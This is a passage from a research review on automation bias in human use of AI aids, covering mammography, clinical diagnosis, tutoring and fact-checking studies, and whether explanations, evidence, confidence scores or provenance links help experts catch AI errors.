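*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment mentioned earlier, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. They assigned each mammogram to a standard BI-RADS category, which describes how suspicious the image looks and guides what happens next. In the first 10 cases, every suggestion was right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. In the next 40, the researchers included 12 wrong suggestions.

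| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half of those cases wrong. Moderate experience made little difference to overall accuracy, but it did reduce bias towards suggestions that made a mammogram look more suspicious than it was. On the researchers' measure of this bias, inexperienced radiologists scored 4.0, moderately experienced ones 2.4 and very experienced ones 1.2.

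Because every case came with a suggestion, the experiment can't show how well the radiologists would have done alone. Some of the 12 cases may have been hard for them anyway, and right suggestions probably raised their scores on the others. The differences in the table therefore don't measure how many correct answers the radiologists gave up.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, compared the same readers with and without AI. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious areas. Cameras tracked their eyes both times. The researchers deliberately chose many cases that the AI got wrong. The AI had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and raised false alarms on 14 of the 20 cases without cancer.

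On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% (about 10 cancers) without AI to 39% (five or six) with it. This is over-reliance in the strict sense, because readers did worse than they had unaided. The unaided reading always came first, so the AI may not be the only cause of the drop, but a second look at the same images would be more likely to improve detection than to reduce it.

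The readers also made slightly fewer fixations (pauses of the eyes on one spot) on these images, at 0.44 per second compared with 0.47 without AI. The researchers, quoted by Hall (2026) in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, interpret this as reduced search effort when the AI failed to mark the right area. But the difference is only about one fixation in a 30-second reading. This seems too small to explain the whole fall in detection, so some readers may have looked at a suspicious area and decided it was unimportant because the AI had not marked it.

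False alarms did less damage. On the 14 healthy cases that the AI wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared 39% with AI and 21% without it. The system gave each mark a score out of 100, and low scores may have reassured readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram whose marks scored between 10 and 35. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked it for recall without AI, and two did with AI.

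Taib and colleagues conclude that manufacturers should prioritize reducing missed cancers. The obvious way to do this is to have the system mark more areas, but each extra mark takes up the reader's time. AuntMinnie reports that median reading time was 25 seconds for cases with no marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more. Too many marks would add to the workload that makes people check less carefully.

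AI marks can also help radiologists look in the right place. Hall (2025) reported on another eye-tracking study, in which 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms. With AI support, they looked longer at areas containing lesions and were better at distinguishing cancer from normal tissue, as measured across all decision thresholds. Their detection rate, false-alarm rate and reading time did not change significantly. However, radiologists who habitually follow marks can look in the wrong place when a lesion is unmarked.

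### Physicians trained to be critical of AI

Training may not prevent these errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The course covered what language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

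Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use ordinary medical resources and choose whether to consult recommendations from the language model ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned half the physicians to receive the model's unmodified recommendations. For the other half, they inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three doctors then scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in.

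Physicians who received unmodified recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who received erroneous recommendations in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. These averages appear to cover all six cases, so the difference was probably larger in the three with erroneous recommendations.

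The training did not fully protect these physicians from the model's errors. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. It also had no group that worked without AI. Some physicians may have got the flawed cases wrong because they didn't know the right diagnosis, rather than because the model's output led them to abandon it.

Studies that use written cases and planted errors also differ from ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, compared the clinical notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help with those of physicians who did not. A program trained to tell the two sets apart did little better than chance, and the notes did not differ significantly in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is good evidence that the physicians were not simply copying the chatbot's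 assessments, but the comparison did not measure how they responded when the chatbot was wrong.

### Experts who overrule right answers

An expert who trusts her own judgment more will accept fewer wrong suggestions, but she may also accept fewer right ones. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, found this among 47 trained tutors and 48 people without tutoring experience whom they recruited online. Participants read tutors' messages praising students and judged whether the praise was effective. Effective praise is specific and sincere, and credits the student's effort instead of innate ability. Two senior tutors and a learning scientist had already determined the correct answers.

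Participants judged 20 messages without AI and 20 in each of four versions with it. The simplest version showed only a GPT-4 model's verdict, and the others added explanations. The researchers selected the messages so that the AI was right 80% of the time, and they ensured that its first five suggestions were correct so that participants wouldn't lose confidence in it early.

Participants did not record an answer before seeing the AI's, so nobody can tell which answers they changed. But their results without AI show roughly how often they would have been wrong anyway. The table compares those results with the results from the version that showed only a verdict.

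| Share of wrong answers | Tutors without AI | Tutors with AI | Non-tutors without AI | Non-tutors with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 51.6% | 66.0% | 53.6% | 75.5% |
| When the AI was right | 25.1% | 20.6% | 22.3% | 13.4% |

The tutors moved towards the AI's answers less than the non-tutors did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. This suggests that they were more sceptical of the AI in general, not better at spotting its mistakes. Since the AI was right four times out of five, scepticism was a poor strategy. The AI's verdict raised the tutors' overall accuracy from 69.6% to 70.3% and the non-tutors' from 71.4% to 74.2%. Both groups could have scored 80% by accepting every suggestion. At these error rates, the tutors would have beaten the non-tutors only if the AI had been right less than 57% of the time.

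Chen and colleagues are generous in calling the tutors experts. The tutors were 22 years old on average, compared with 39 for the non-tutors, and were no more accurate than the non-tutors when neither group had AI. The study is therefore stronger evidence about people who have reason to think of themselves as experts than about people who perform better. Perhaps training gave the tutors confidence in their own standards of good praise without bringing those standards closer to the senior tutors'.

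Radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment also chose a wrong category in about 18% to 20% of the cases where the suggestion was right. Unlike the most experienced tutors, the most experienced radiologists did so no more often than the others. Some of these disagreements may have been between neighbouring categories, where a radiologist can reasonably differ from the official answer.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues varied whether professional radiologists saw an AI's predictions. Seeing them did not reliably improve the radiologists' diagnoses. On average, the radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own. They also treated its prediction as independent evidence, although both judgments were based partly on the same image. This second mistake makes radiologists overconfident when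 the AI agrees with them, because the same feature of the image may have led both to the same error.

These results are compatible with the evidence of automation bias. A radiologist can give an AI too little weight on average and still follow it when it is wrong, especially on cases she finds hard. Telling experts to trust the AI less would therefore prevent some errors and cause others, so to do better overall they have to know which suggestions to doubt.

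### What expertise protects against

Experts can check an AI's answer against what they already know. This knowledge protects against mistakes, since Sánchez's review notes that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic errors about as much as biased thinking does. It should help most when an output explicitly states something that conflicts with what the expert knows well. Consistent with this, Dratsch and colleagues found that the most experienced radiologists were the hardest to mislead with a wrong category. But even they accepted many errors, and only a great deal of experience made a large difference.

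Knowledge is less useful when nothing prompts the expert to apply it. In Taib and colleagues' study, readers working without the AI found most of the cancers that it missed, but they found far fewer of those cancers when working with it. All of them knew how to read mammograms, so the problem was inattention or reluctance to overrule the AI when it flagged nothing. Experience did not prevent the drop, though it may have limited it, since the study had no inexperienced group for comparison.

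Seniority does not prevent experts from overruling right answers either. An expert's confidence is useful only if it is higher when she is right and the AI is wrong. Chen and colleagues' tutors had the scepticism of experts but were no more accurate, so they lost some of the benefit of a better judge.

Hall quotes an editorial on the eye-tracking study in which the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that experienced mammogram readers who are used to an AI performing well may overlook a decline after a software update to the AI or the mammography machine. She recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on cases that represent its own patients, and the unnoticed failure of the sepsis model is another reason to do so.

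## Should the interface show evidence, an explanation or a verdict?

An expert's ability to tell which outputs to doubt depends partly on what the interface shows her. Suppose she is checking the claim that strawberries are a good source of vitamin C. The system could show a verdict ("accurate"), an explanation (100 grams of strawberries cover an adult's daily need), or evidence, such as a line from a food database listing 58.8 milligrams per 100 grams and a line from a health website giving the daily need as 40 milligrams. Jain and colleagues use much the same example in their fact-checking study.

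An explanation in this sense is an argument for the answer. It doesn't necessarily describe how the model arrived at the answer, as Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*.

### Do explanations expose errors or hide them?

The argument for explanations is that they let an expert see faulty reasoning. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, a radiologist has good reason to distrust the diagnosis. The argument against explanations is that they persuade people to accept the AI's answer, whether it is right or wrong.

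Fok and Weld (2023) give the lung example in *In Search of Verifiability*, but they think such obvious giveaways are rare because an AI often makes a mistake for a believable reason. In another of their examples, a system calls a film review positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The reviewer ends by calling the film terrible, so only someone who reads the whole review will find the mistake. An AI may also give a bad reason for a right answer, and an expert who spots this may reject the answer or have to work it out from scratch.

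Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. If an AI says Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia that gives his birthplace, the reader can verify the answer by reading that sentence. The highlighted praise in the film review looks similar on screen but doesn't let the reader verify the AI's answer. On this view, it matters little for a single decision whether the explanation faithfully describes the AI's reasoning.

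Fok and Weld tabulated 29 results from earlier experiments. In 24, the explanation did not let people verify the AI's answer. In 21 of those, the person and AI together failed to beat the better of the two alone. In the other three they succeeded, but they also did so when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. In the five results where the explanation did allow verification, the pair beat both the person and the AI alone. The pattern is striking, but it includes only five such successes, and Fok and Weld sorted the explanations after the results were known.

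Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested a similar idea in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). Crowd workers chose which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its path ran through a wall.

In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In large mazes (50 by 50), people accepted them less often when the path was highlighted, because following a line is much easier than solving the maze. This fits the account that people choose whether to check depending on how much effort it takes. When the AI gave the same path as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), people accepted wrong suggestions about as often as they did with no explanation.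 In a small follow-up, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw this version accepted no wrong suggestions.

So explanations can reduce over-reliance, but the conditions here were unusually favourable because every wrong explanation contained a visible error that anyone could recognise. When a language model argues for a wrong diagnosis, a physician has to know enough medicine to see which step fails.

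### Ten ways to show the same work

Jain and colleagues tested the parts of an AI's work separately to find out which ones help. They used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini model gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers rated each sentence, and their majority rating counted as the truth.

The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained for the task. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web and picked out word-for-word quotations. It then wrote an argument from the quotations about whether each claim was accurate, and gave a verdict on the whole sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted results and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with that verdict. There were two possible verdicts, so confidence ranged from 50% to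 100%.

The AI's accuracy was 87.7%, against 75.1% for the 475 unaided crowd workers individually and 80.6% for their majority vote. For confidence-based routing, the researchers kept the AI's verdict where its confidence was above 62% and used the crowd's majority vote for the other 280 sentences. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the crowd 71.3%, so routing added about 30 right answers and raised accuracy on the full set to 89.3%.

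Routing worked because the AI's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy, and because people's accuracy fell less than the AI's on sentences that were hard for the AI. Xu and colleagues' model gave no such guide, and routing gained almost nothing there. Jain and colleagues' 1.6-point gain may slightly overstate the benefit of routing, because they chose the 62% threshold for its results on the same sentences.

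They next asked whether the AI could help people with the doubtful sentences, even though it was worse at them than people were. Ten separate groups, with an average of 72 crowd workers each, saw different displays:

- One group had no help from the AI.
- One saw only its search queries and results.
- One saw the search results and the quotations it had selected as evidence.
- Six saw various combinations of its verdict, its confidence, and its evidence with reasoning.
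- One saw a one-turn debate, in which the AI argued side by side that the sentence was accurate and that it was inaccurate.

The table gives individual accuracy on the 280 doubtful sentences for five of the groups. The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row and the AI's accuracy on these sentences.

| What people saw | All 280 sentences | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
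|---|---|---|---|
| No help from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| One-turn debate | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

Quoted evidence was the only form of help that significantly raised accuracy. It helped when the AI was right and did no harm when the AI was wrong. One plausible reason is that the AI sometimes found the right passage but drew the wrong conclusion from it, and a person who saw only the passage could still draw the right one.

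Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped people most when the AI was right, but harmed them about as much when it was wrong, because they over-relied on it. Showing a verdict with a confidence score also led to over-reliance.

The best display therefore depends on how often the AI is right. If the rates in the table held elsewhere, the display with a verdict would be more accurate than evidence alone once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. Above about 76%, accepting the AI's verdict without any human check would be more accurate than either display. So if accuracy is the only aim, showing people the verdict would be the best option only in the narrow range between those two thresholds. Both thresholds are rough, because the rates would change with the difficulty of the sentences.

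The debate caused no over-reliance, but it also didn't help when the AI was right. People may have ignored it. It contained twice as much text as the next longest display, and the researchers had not trained the model to argue both sides. The result therefore provides little evidence about debates that run for several rounds.

Some of the differences between displays are less certain than they look. If evidence made no difference, a gain this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time. But the researchers compared nine displays with the unaided group, and the result would not remain significant after a strict correction for nine tests. Evidence was also not significantly better than most of the other displays. The results also don't establish that a bare verdict is harmless. The effect of showing a verdict with confidence on over-reliance was barely significant, while an effect of almost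 the same size in another display narrowly missed significance.

Jain and colleagues offered some participants a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right, but these participants still over-relied on the display with reasoning and a verdict. In the maze experiments, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent. The results may differ because the two bonuses worked differently, but the mazes also gave people something easy to check. Someone who wants to test an argument about an obscure fact may not know where to start.

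### More practised raters gained less

Jain and colleagues reached their highest reported accuracy, 91.3%, by routing the doubtful sentences to people who saw the quoted evidence. They invited everyone who had taken part before to use the evidence display, and 264 people did. Their majority verdict was right on 84.5% of the doubtful sentences. But the researchers compared the 91.3% with 89.3% from the first wave of unaided raters, many of whom had less practice, so the two-point difference mixes the effects of evidence and experience.

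A later wave allows a fairer comparison. Crowd workers from the same pool, who had by then done more fact-checking, rated the full set of sentences with and without help. Unaided individuals were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1%. On the doubtful sentences, they were right 74.1% of the time without help, slightly more often than the earlier group had been with evidence.

Evidence no longer made a significant difference to these raters. The full display, with reasoning, verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. The table shows the resulting accuracy of the combined system, in which the raters' majority verdict replaced the AI's on doubtful sentences.

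| Who rated the doubtful sentences | Earlier waves | Later wave |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | 87.7% | 87.7% |
| People without help | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| People with quoted evidence | 91.3% | 90.5% |
| People with the full display | Not tested by majority vote | 88.9% |

In the later wave, evidence added 0.2 points to the gain from routing. That wave had fewer ratings per sentence, and majority votes are less accurate when fewer people vote, so the fall from 91.3% to 90.5% does not show a decline in skill.

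Jain and colleagues attribute the higher unaided accuracy to practice, which probably explains part of it, and participants had also practised on other teams' fact-checking tasks. But people chose whether to return, and those who found the work difficult or dull may have been less likely to. The researchers compared the averages of different groups, so they can't distinguish people improving from weaker raters leaving. They also give two figures for the first wave's majority accuracy, 80.6% and 84.7%. The later majority was right 85.8% of the time, only 1.1 percentage points above the higher figure.

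For professionals, how the later raters responded to help matters more than why they were better. Professional fact-checkers are probably more like the later raters than the earlier ones, which is a reason to expect smaller gains from evidence and more harm from a verdict. They might still value having the evidence gathered for them if it saved time, but every form of help here made crowd workers slower, and search results alone slowed them most.

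The raters in all waves judged isolated sentences and could use the web. A doctor checking a discharge note has the patient's record instead, and some of what she needs to know may not be written down anywhere. The AI is also dated, and a newer one would probably get fewer of these sentences wrong.

### Sources that people rarely open

Many chatbots give a list of links rather than quotations. Kim and colleagues tested such links with 308 American adults recruited online, who each answered eight difficult two-choice factual questions. Each question came with an AI's answer, which was wrong half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither.

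| What came with the AI's answer | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% |
| Links | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Links made people follow right answers more often and wrong answers less often. Adding an explanation to the links removed most of the protection against wrong answers. All the averages are close to chance because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong.

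An AI that was wrong half the time would be useless for most purposes. If it were right 80% of the time and people behaved the same way, an explanation with links would be the best display, scoring 68.5%, and links alone would score 65.1%. Accepting every answer would score 80%. As in Jain and colleagues' study, the more persuasive display looks better as the AI improves, but so does accepting every answer without a person checking it.

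Participants clicked on a link in only about a quarter of the cases where links were available, and 189 of the 308 never clicked at all. When the AI was wrong, those who clicked were right 37.0% of the time and those who did not were right 24.2% of the time. Some of that gap may exist because more careful people are more likely to click. Most of those who clicked still got the wrong answer, although the linked pages were genuine, relevant and mostly accurate.

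An interface can save users the click by showing the source passage on the screen. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), non-experts checked details that an AI had supposedly extracted from news articles about science. About 30% of the details were wrong. For example, one gave a study's location as Alberta, Canada, when the article described a study in Scotland. Participants saw the whole article, the three paragraphs that shared the most words with the detail, or a language model's explanation of why the detail was right.

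People judged the entries about as accurately with the three paragraphs as with the whole article, and they were faster. The explanations also saved time, but people who saw them missed more errors. These explanations were particularly one-sided because the researchers had instructed the model to justify each entry, right or wrong. The model occasionally generated an explanation against the entry anyway, and the researchers left those in.

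Someone who reads only three retrieved paragraphs can't see the rest of the article, so they may not notice when a summary of findings leaves out a condition stated elsewhere. Irons and colleagues suggest that people checking more complex answers may do better with the full source. They also found preliminary evidence that inappropriate reliance was worse for such answers. This matters for professionals, who more often check an interpretation than a place name.

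### Showing how sure the AI is

Showing a confidence score, which can signal when to be careful without arguing for an answer, did little good in Jain and colleagues' study. The AI's confidence was 62% or less on every doubtful sentence, and it was right on 60.5% of them, so the low scores were warranted. People who saw a low score beside the verdict still followed wrong verdicts. Adding the score to a display that already had evidence, reasoning and a verdict changed little. When the AI was right, people were right 84% of the time with the score and 86% without it, and they over-relied on the AI either way.

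The same score was useful for deciding which sentences people should check, but it did not help them check those sentences. If 100 sentences all have a score of 60%, the score doesn't show which 40 verdicts are wrong, so a person with nothing else to go on does best by accepting all 100. To do better, she needs information about the particular sentence. Vaccaro and colleagues' pooled experiments, in which showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference, are consistent with this.

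It might help more to show why the AI is unsure. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Show me the evidence* with 208 crowd workers, who each looked at eight claims from professional fact-checking sites. They saw an AI's verdict with its certainty as a percentage, and could open two evidence documents in the same window. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict. Others saw an explanation of the uncertainty, which pointed to passages in the documents that agreed or conflicted. The workers then decided whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

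Participants named the documents as their most useful source of information in every condition, whether the AI was right or wrong and whether it was certain or not. They used the documents somewhat less when they had an explanation. Participants who trusted the system more relied more on explanations, and those who trusted it less relied more on the documents.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that includes the experiment, reports that neither kind of explanation increased over-reliance compared with no explanation. This differs from what Kim and colleagues and Irons and colleagues found. Easy access to the documents may explain the difference, since some participants described using them to see through persuasive but misleading explanations. The choice also differed, because participants who doubted a verdict could choose "do more research",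 which is easier than committing to the opposite answer.

In the first sessions of a pilot for the experiment, participants judged for themselves whether each claim was true, with no time limit. They often read the documents and ignored the AI, which suggests that people strongly prefer evidence when they have time to read it. Warren and colleagues then changed the question and set a limit of five minutes per claim to make people engage with the AI. An organisation that wants independent checks might prefer the original design.

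People can also notice uncertainty when an AI contradicts itself. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the AI's answer to one question was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People were right 30.3% of the time when the explanation for a wrong answer contained a contradiction, and 16.7% when it was consistent. The contradictions arose by chance, in only three of the 12 wrong explanations, so differences between the questions may account for some of the gap.

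Contradictions between answers can serve the same purpose. In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people questioned ChatGPT freely. One noticed that it had changed the year it gave for Tesla's first car, asked three more rounds of questions and reached the right answer. But an expert can't rely on contradictions to reveal errors. About 70% of the answers people gave after seeing a self-contradictory explanation still agreed with the AI, and a model that is consistently wrong produces no contradictions to notice.

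### Explanations and trained tutors

None of these experiments tested professionals on their own work. The closest evidence on explanations comes from the trained tutors in Chen and colleagues' study of praise. The tutors saw the AI's verdict on its own and in versions that added written reasoning, highlights on the phrases the AI classified as meeting the standard for good praise, or both.

When the AI was wrong, tutors gave the wrong answer 66.0% of the time with the verdict alone, 75.0% with written reasoning and 65.4% with highlighting. For people without tutoring experience, the figures were 75.5%, 79.7% and 79.2%. Across both groups, written reasoning significantly increased over-reliance, while highlighting did not. Persuasive arguments clearly could still mislead tutors despite their training, and written reasoning increased their errors, if anything, by more (9.0 percentage points,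 compared with 4.2 for people without tutoring experience).

Written reasoning also made people less likely to overrule right answers. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, and neither kind of explanation significantly changed accuracy. Both took time to read. Tutors had averaged 6.7 seconds per message without AI. They averaged 5.9 seconds with the verdict alone, 10.3 seconds with written reasoning and 11.1 seconds with highlighting.

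## Do links from claims to sources make checking better?

A drafted discharge letter or literature review may contain dozens of statements, and to check one, an expert first has to find the right passage in the source. **Provenance** is the recorded link from a statement in an output to the source passage that supports it. Many chatbots link a paragraph to a whole document, which leaves most of the search to the reader. Some newer interfaces link each claim to a few sentences. This can save an expert time if the links are right, but software chooses the links and can get them wrong.

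### One sentence through the pipeline

Suppose a language model drafts this sentence for a hospital discharge letter: "Mr Ellis started apixaban after a scan showed a clot in his lung, and he has no history of bleeding." Apixaban treats blood clots but makes bleeding more likely. The patient is invented, and so is his record, which includes these entries:

| Entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Drug chart, 2 March | Apixaban 10 mg, first dose 21:00 |
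| Scan report, 3 March | Pulmonary embolism, right lower lobe |
| Nursing note, 4 March | No bleeding overnight |
| Ward plan, 5 March | Repeat kidney function test in one week |
| Family doctor's letter, 2019 | Admitted with haematemesis from a gastric ulcer |

The software first splits the sentence into claims that it can check one at a time: a scan showed a clot in the lung, Mr Ellis started apixaban, and he has no history of bleeding. This split drops the word "after". Mr Ellis took his first dose the evening before the scan, so the original sentence gets the order wrong even though the first two claims are true.

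Splitting too little can hide which part of a claim is wrong. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one behind the routing experiment) gives the example of a summary in which Hurricane Harvey makes landfall near Rockport, Texas, as a Category 5 storm. The sources give the same place but Category 4. The paper's system treats this as one claim and labels it contradicted, so a reader has to open the explanation to learn that only the category is wrong.

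The software can also miss a claim, and the reader then gets neither a link nor a warning. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested the claim-splitting step of its own interface on biomedical abstracts, and the step found 88% of the claims that human annotators had marked. It found 62% in a second test, but a language model had written the reference claims for that test, so some of the misses may be faults in the reference set.

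**Retrieval.** Next, the software searches the record for passages that might bear on each claim. One method is to count shared words. Xu and colleagues' system calculates

overlap = words in both the claim and the source sentence / words in the claim

The nursing note shares two of the six words in "He has no history of bleeding" ("no" and "bleeding"), an overlap of 33%. The 2019 letter shares none, although it mentions haematemesis (vomiting blood), which proves the claim false. Comparing meanings instead of words might find the letter, so the system keeps any sentence that scores high enough on either measure. Lower thresholds would catch more relevant entries, but also more irrelevant ones.

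A language model then usually judges whether the retrieved passages support the claim, contradict it or do neither. If retrieval has missed the 2019 letter, the model may have only the nursing note as evidence. A strict model would classify that evidence as insufficient, since one night without bleeding doesn't establish a lifelong history, but a lenient one might mark the claim as supported. The new letter would then contain a false statement with a real citation, and a hurried doctor who opened the link would see a genuine note about bleeding.

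Mistakes of this kind are easy to make with real notes. *One note in three* (2026), a study of three AI scribes already in use, found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the notes it sampled. Some notes of telephone consultations presented the patient's history as findings from a physical examination. If a patient says on the phone that her ankle is swollen and the note records swelling on examination, a link to her words will seem to support the note, although nobody examined her.

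A reviewing model's strictness depends heavily on its instructions. In *One note in three*, the reviewing model confirmed 9.3% of suspected failures under one instruction and 79.0% under another, with nothing else changed. Under the same strict instruction, one family of models flagged 54.8% of the notes and another flagged 27.8%. An expert who sees a claim marked "supported" therefore can't tell how far to trust the mark unless she knows how the system reached it.

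**Display.** Finally, the interface shows the results. For Mr Ellis, a good display would mark the first two claims as supported and the third as contradicted, and would list the kidney test as missing from the letter. These labels are verdicts, and crowd workers in Jain and colleagues' study avoided over-reliance when they saw evidence without a verdict. Warnings can also be ambiguous. Martin-Boyle and colleagues point out that when a claim lacks support, users can't easily tell whether the model made a mistake or the source collection doesn't cover the subject.

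### Passages that reproduce the answer

A simpler way to get links is to ask the model which sentences its answer came from. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) tested this in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* with 500 questions from each of five collections, including legal contracts, scientific papers and encyclopaedia articles. They asked each question again with just the sentences a model had named. This reproduced the original answer in only 53% to 74% of cases on average, depending on which model had named the sentences.

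Their alternative shows a passage only if the same model, given just that passage and the question, gives an equivalent answer. Such a passage counts as verifiable provenance, and it is minimal if removing any one sentence would change the answer. The software first discards large blocks of text that the answer doesn't depend on, then removes sentences until the passage is minimal. For scientific papers of about 9,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the recommended version left 3.3% of the text and cost 1.3 times as much as answering the original question.

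This guarantee covers the model's behaviour, not the truth of its answer. If a model wrongly concluded from "No bleeding overnight" that Mr Ellis had never bled, it could make the same mistake when given only the nursing note, and the note would then pass the test. The note could still help a doctor, because she would recognise how weak the evidence is. But the method searches for passages that lead to the model's answer, so it isn't designed to show her the 2019 letter that contradicts that answer.

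Lin and colleagues also asked eight people to assess answers about police reports, legal documents, scientific papers and financial documents. On a usefulness scale from 1 to 5, participants gave the minimal passages an average of 4.75 and passages retrieved by an ordinary search 3.1. They judged that the minimal passages contained the right amount of information 82% of the time. Without any passages, they often searched by keyword and skimmed about 18 matches to find what they needed.

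Some minimal passages were too short for a human reader. One named a man as the "involved officer" and "reporting officer" in a use-of-force record, which left it unclear whether he had used force. A journalist would need to read more of the report before printing his name.

Lin and colleagues report that "human review effort" fell to between 3% and 12% of a document, but they calculated this from the length of the passages, assuming that people read only those. A careful journalist might not be willing to rely on the passages alone. The study doesn't show how many wrong answers people caught or how long they took.

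### Less trust, but no less reliance

Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested links from individual claims to their sources with 26 scientists and engineers at NASA. Eighteen had six to 20 years of professional experience, and 21 used language models at least weekly. The participants worked with four papers on Mars exploration, none of which they knew well.

Each participant edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words. One compared the methods and findings of the four papers. The other defended one of the papers against likely criticism, as though it were the participant's own manuscript. The researchers suggested spending about 20 minutes on each.

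Participants could question a chatbot, shown beside the draft, about the papers. With PaperTrail, they could click on a claim in the chatbot's answer to see the matching claim in a paper and the evidence for it. Red cards listed relevant claims that the answer had left out, and a bar showed how many it had included. The comparison interface had simpler links, from highlighted sentences in the answer to the original text. Each participant used a different interface for each draft, and the order of the interfaces varied.

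Participants rated their trust in the language model on a questionnaire. To measure reliance, the researchers calculated how much of the draft survived:

reliance = 1 − (words added, deleted or replaced) / (words in the longer version)

The reliance measure left out common words such as "the" and treated forms like "optimise" and "optimised" as the same word. If 200 words of a draft remained and a participant replaced 50 of them, reliance was 0.75.

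| Measure | Simpler links | PaperTrail | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | Yes |
| Reliance on the draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | No |
| Confidence in the edits and final text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | No |
| Mental workload | 4.10 | 4.12 | No |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | Yes |
| Clicks on links and related features | 8.3 | 12.5 | No |

Participants trusted the model less with PaperTrail, but they kept about as much of its text. Those who trusted the model more also edited less when they had the simpler links (a correlation of 0.57), but the correlation was only 0.06 when they had PaperTrail's detailed links. Both figures are imprecise with 26 people, but they suggest that trust predicted editing less well with PaperTrail.

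Martin-Boyle and colleagues offer several explanations. Learning a complicated interface may have distracted participants from editing. Participants may have trusted the model less but trusted PaperTrail to warn them about serious errors. The links may have reassured some people and alarmed others. The researchers also suggest that people fall back on quick judgments when checking is hard, and that participants had little chance to learn when their doubts were justified because they never found out whether their edits had improved the text.

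Lack of time is the most convincing explanation, judging by participants' comments, more than half of which mentioned it. A new question took about 90 seconds to answer, and one participant called the system "excruciatingly slow". Another said that the time limit had made them depend on the AI more and check less. One read none of the papers and assumed that the AI's output was close enough for the task. The researchers excluded 12 of the 38 people who completed the study, some because delays had kept them from engaging with the information, so the study may have understated these problems.

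The interface may also have mattered, because the links were in the chatbot's answers, while the text that participants had to correct was in a separate panel. To check a statement in the draft, they had to ask the chatbot about it, inspect the answer and apply what they learned to the draft. Links in the draft itself would have removed most of this work.

The reliance score, like any count of edits, is a poor measure of checking, since a researcher who corrected two wrong numbers among 200 words would still score 0.99. Nobody assessed whether the final texts were more accurate. The study therefore shows that lower trust didn't lead to more rewriting, but not whether people corrected more errors.

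### Why a different layout did help

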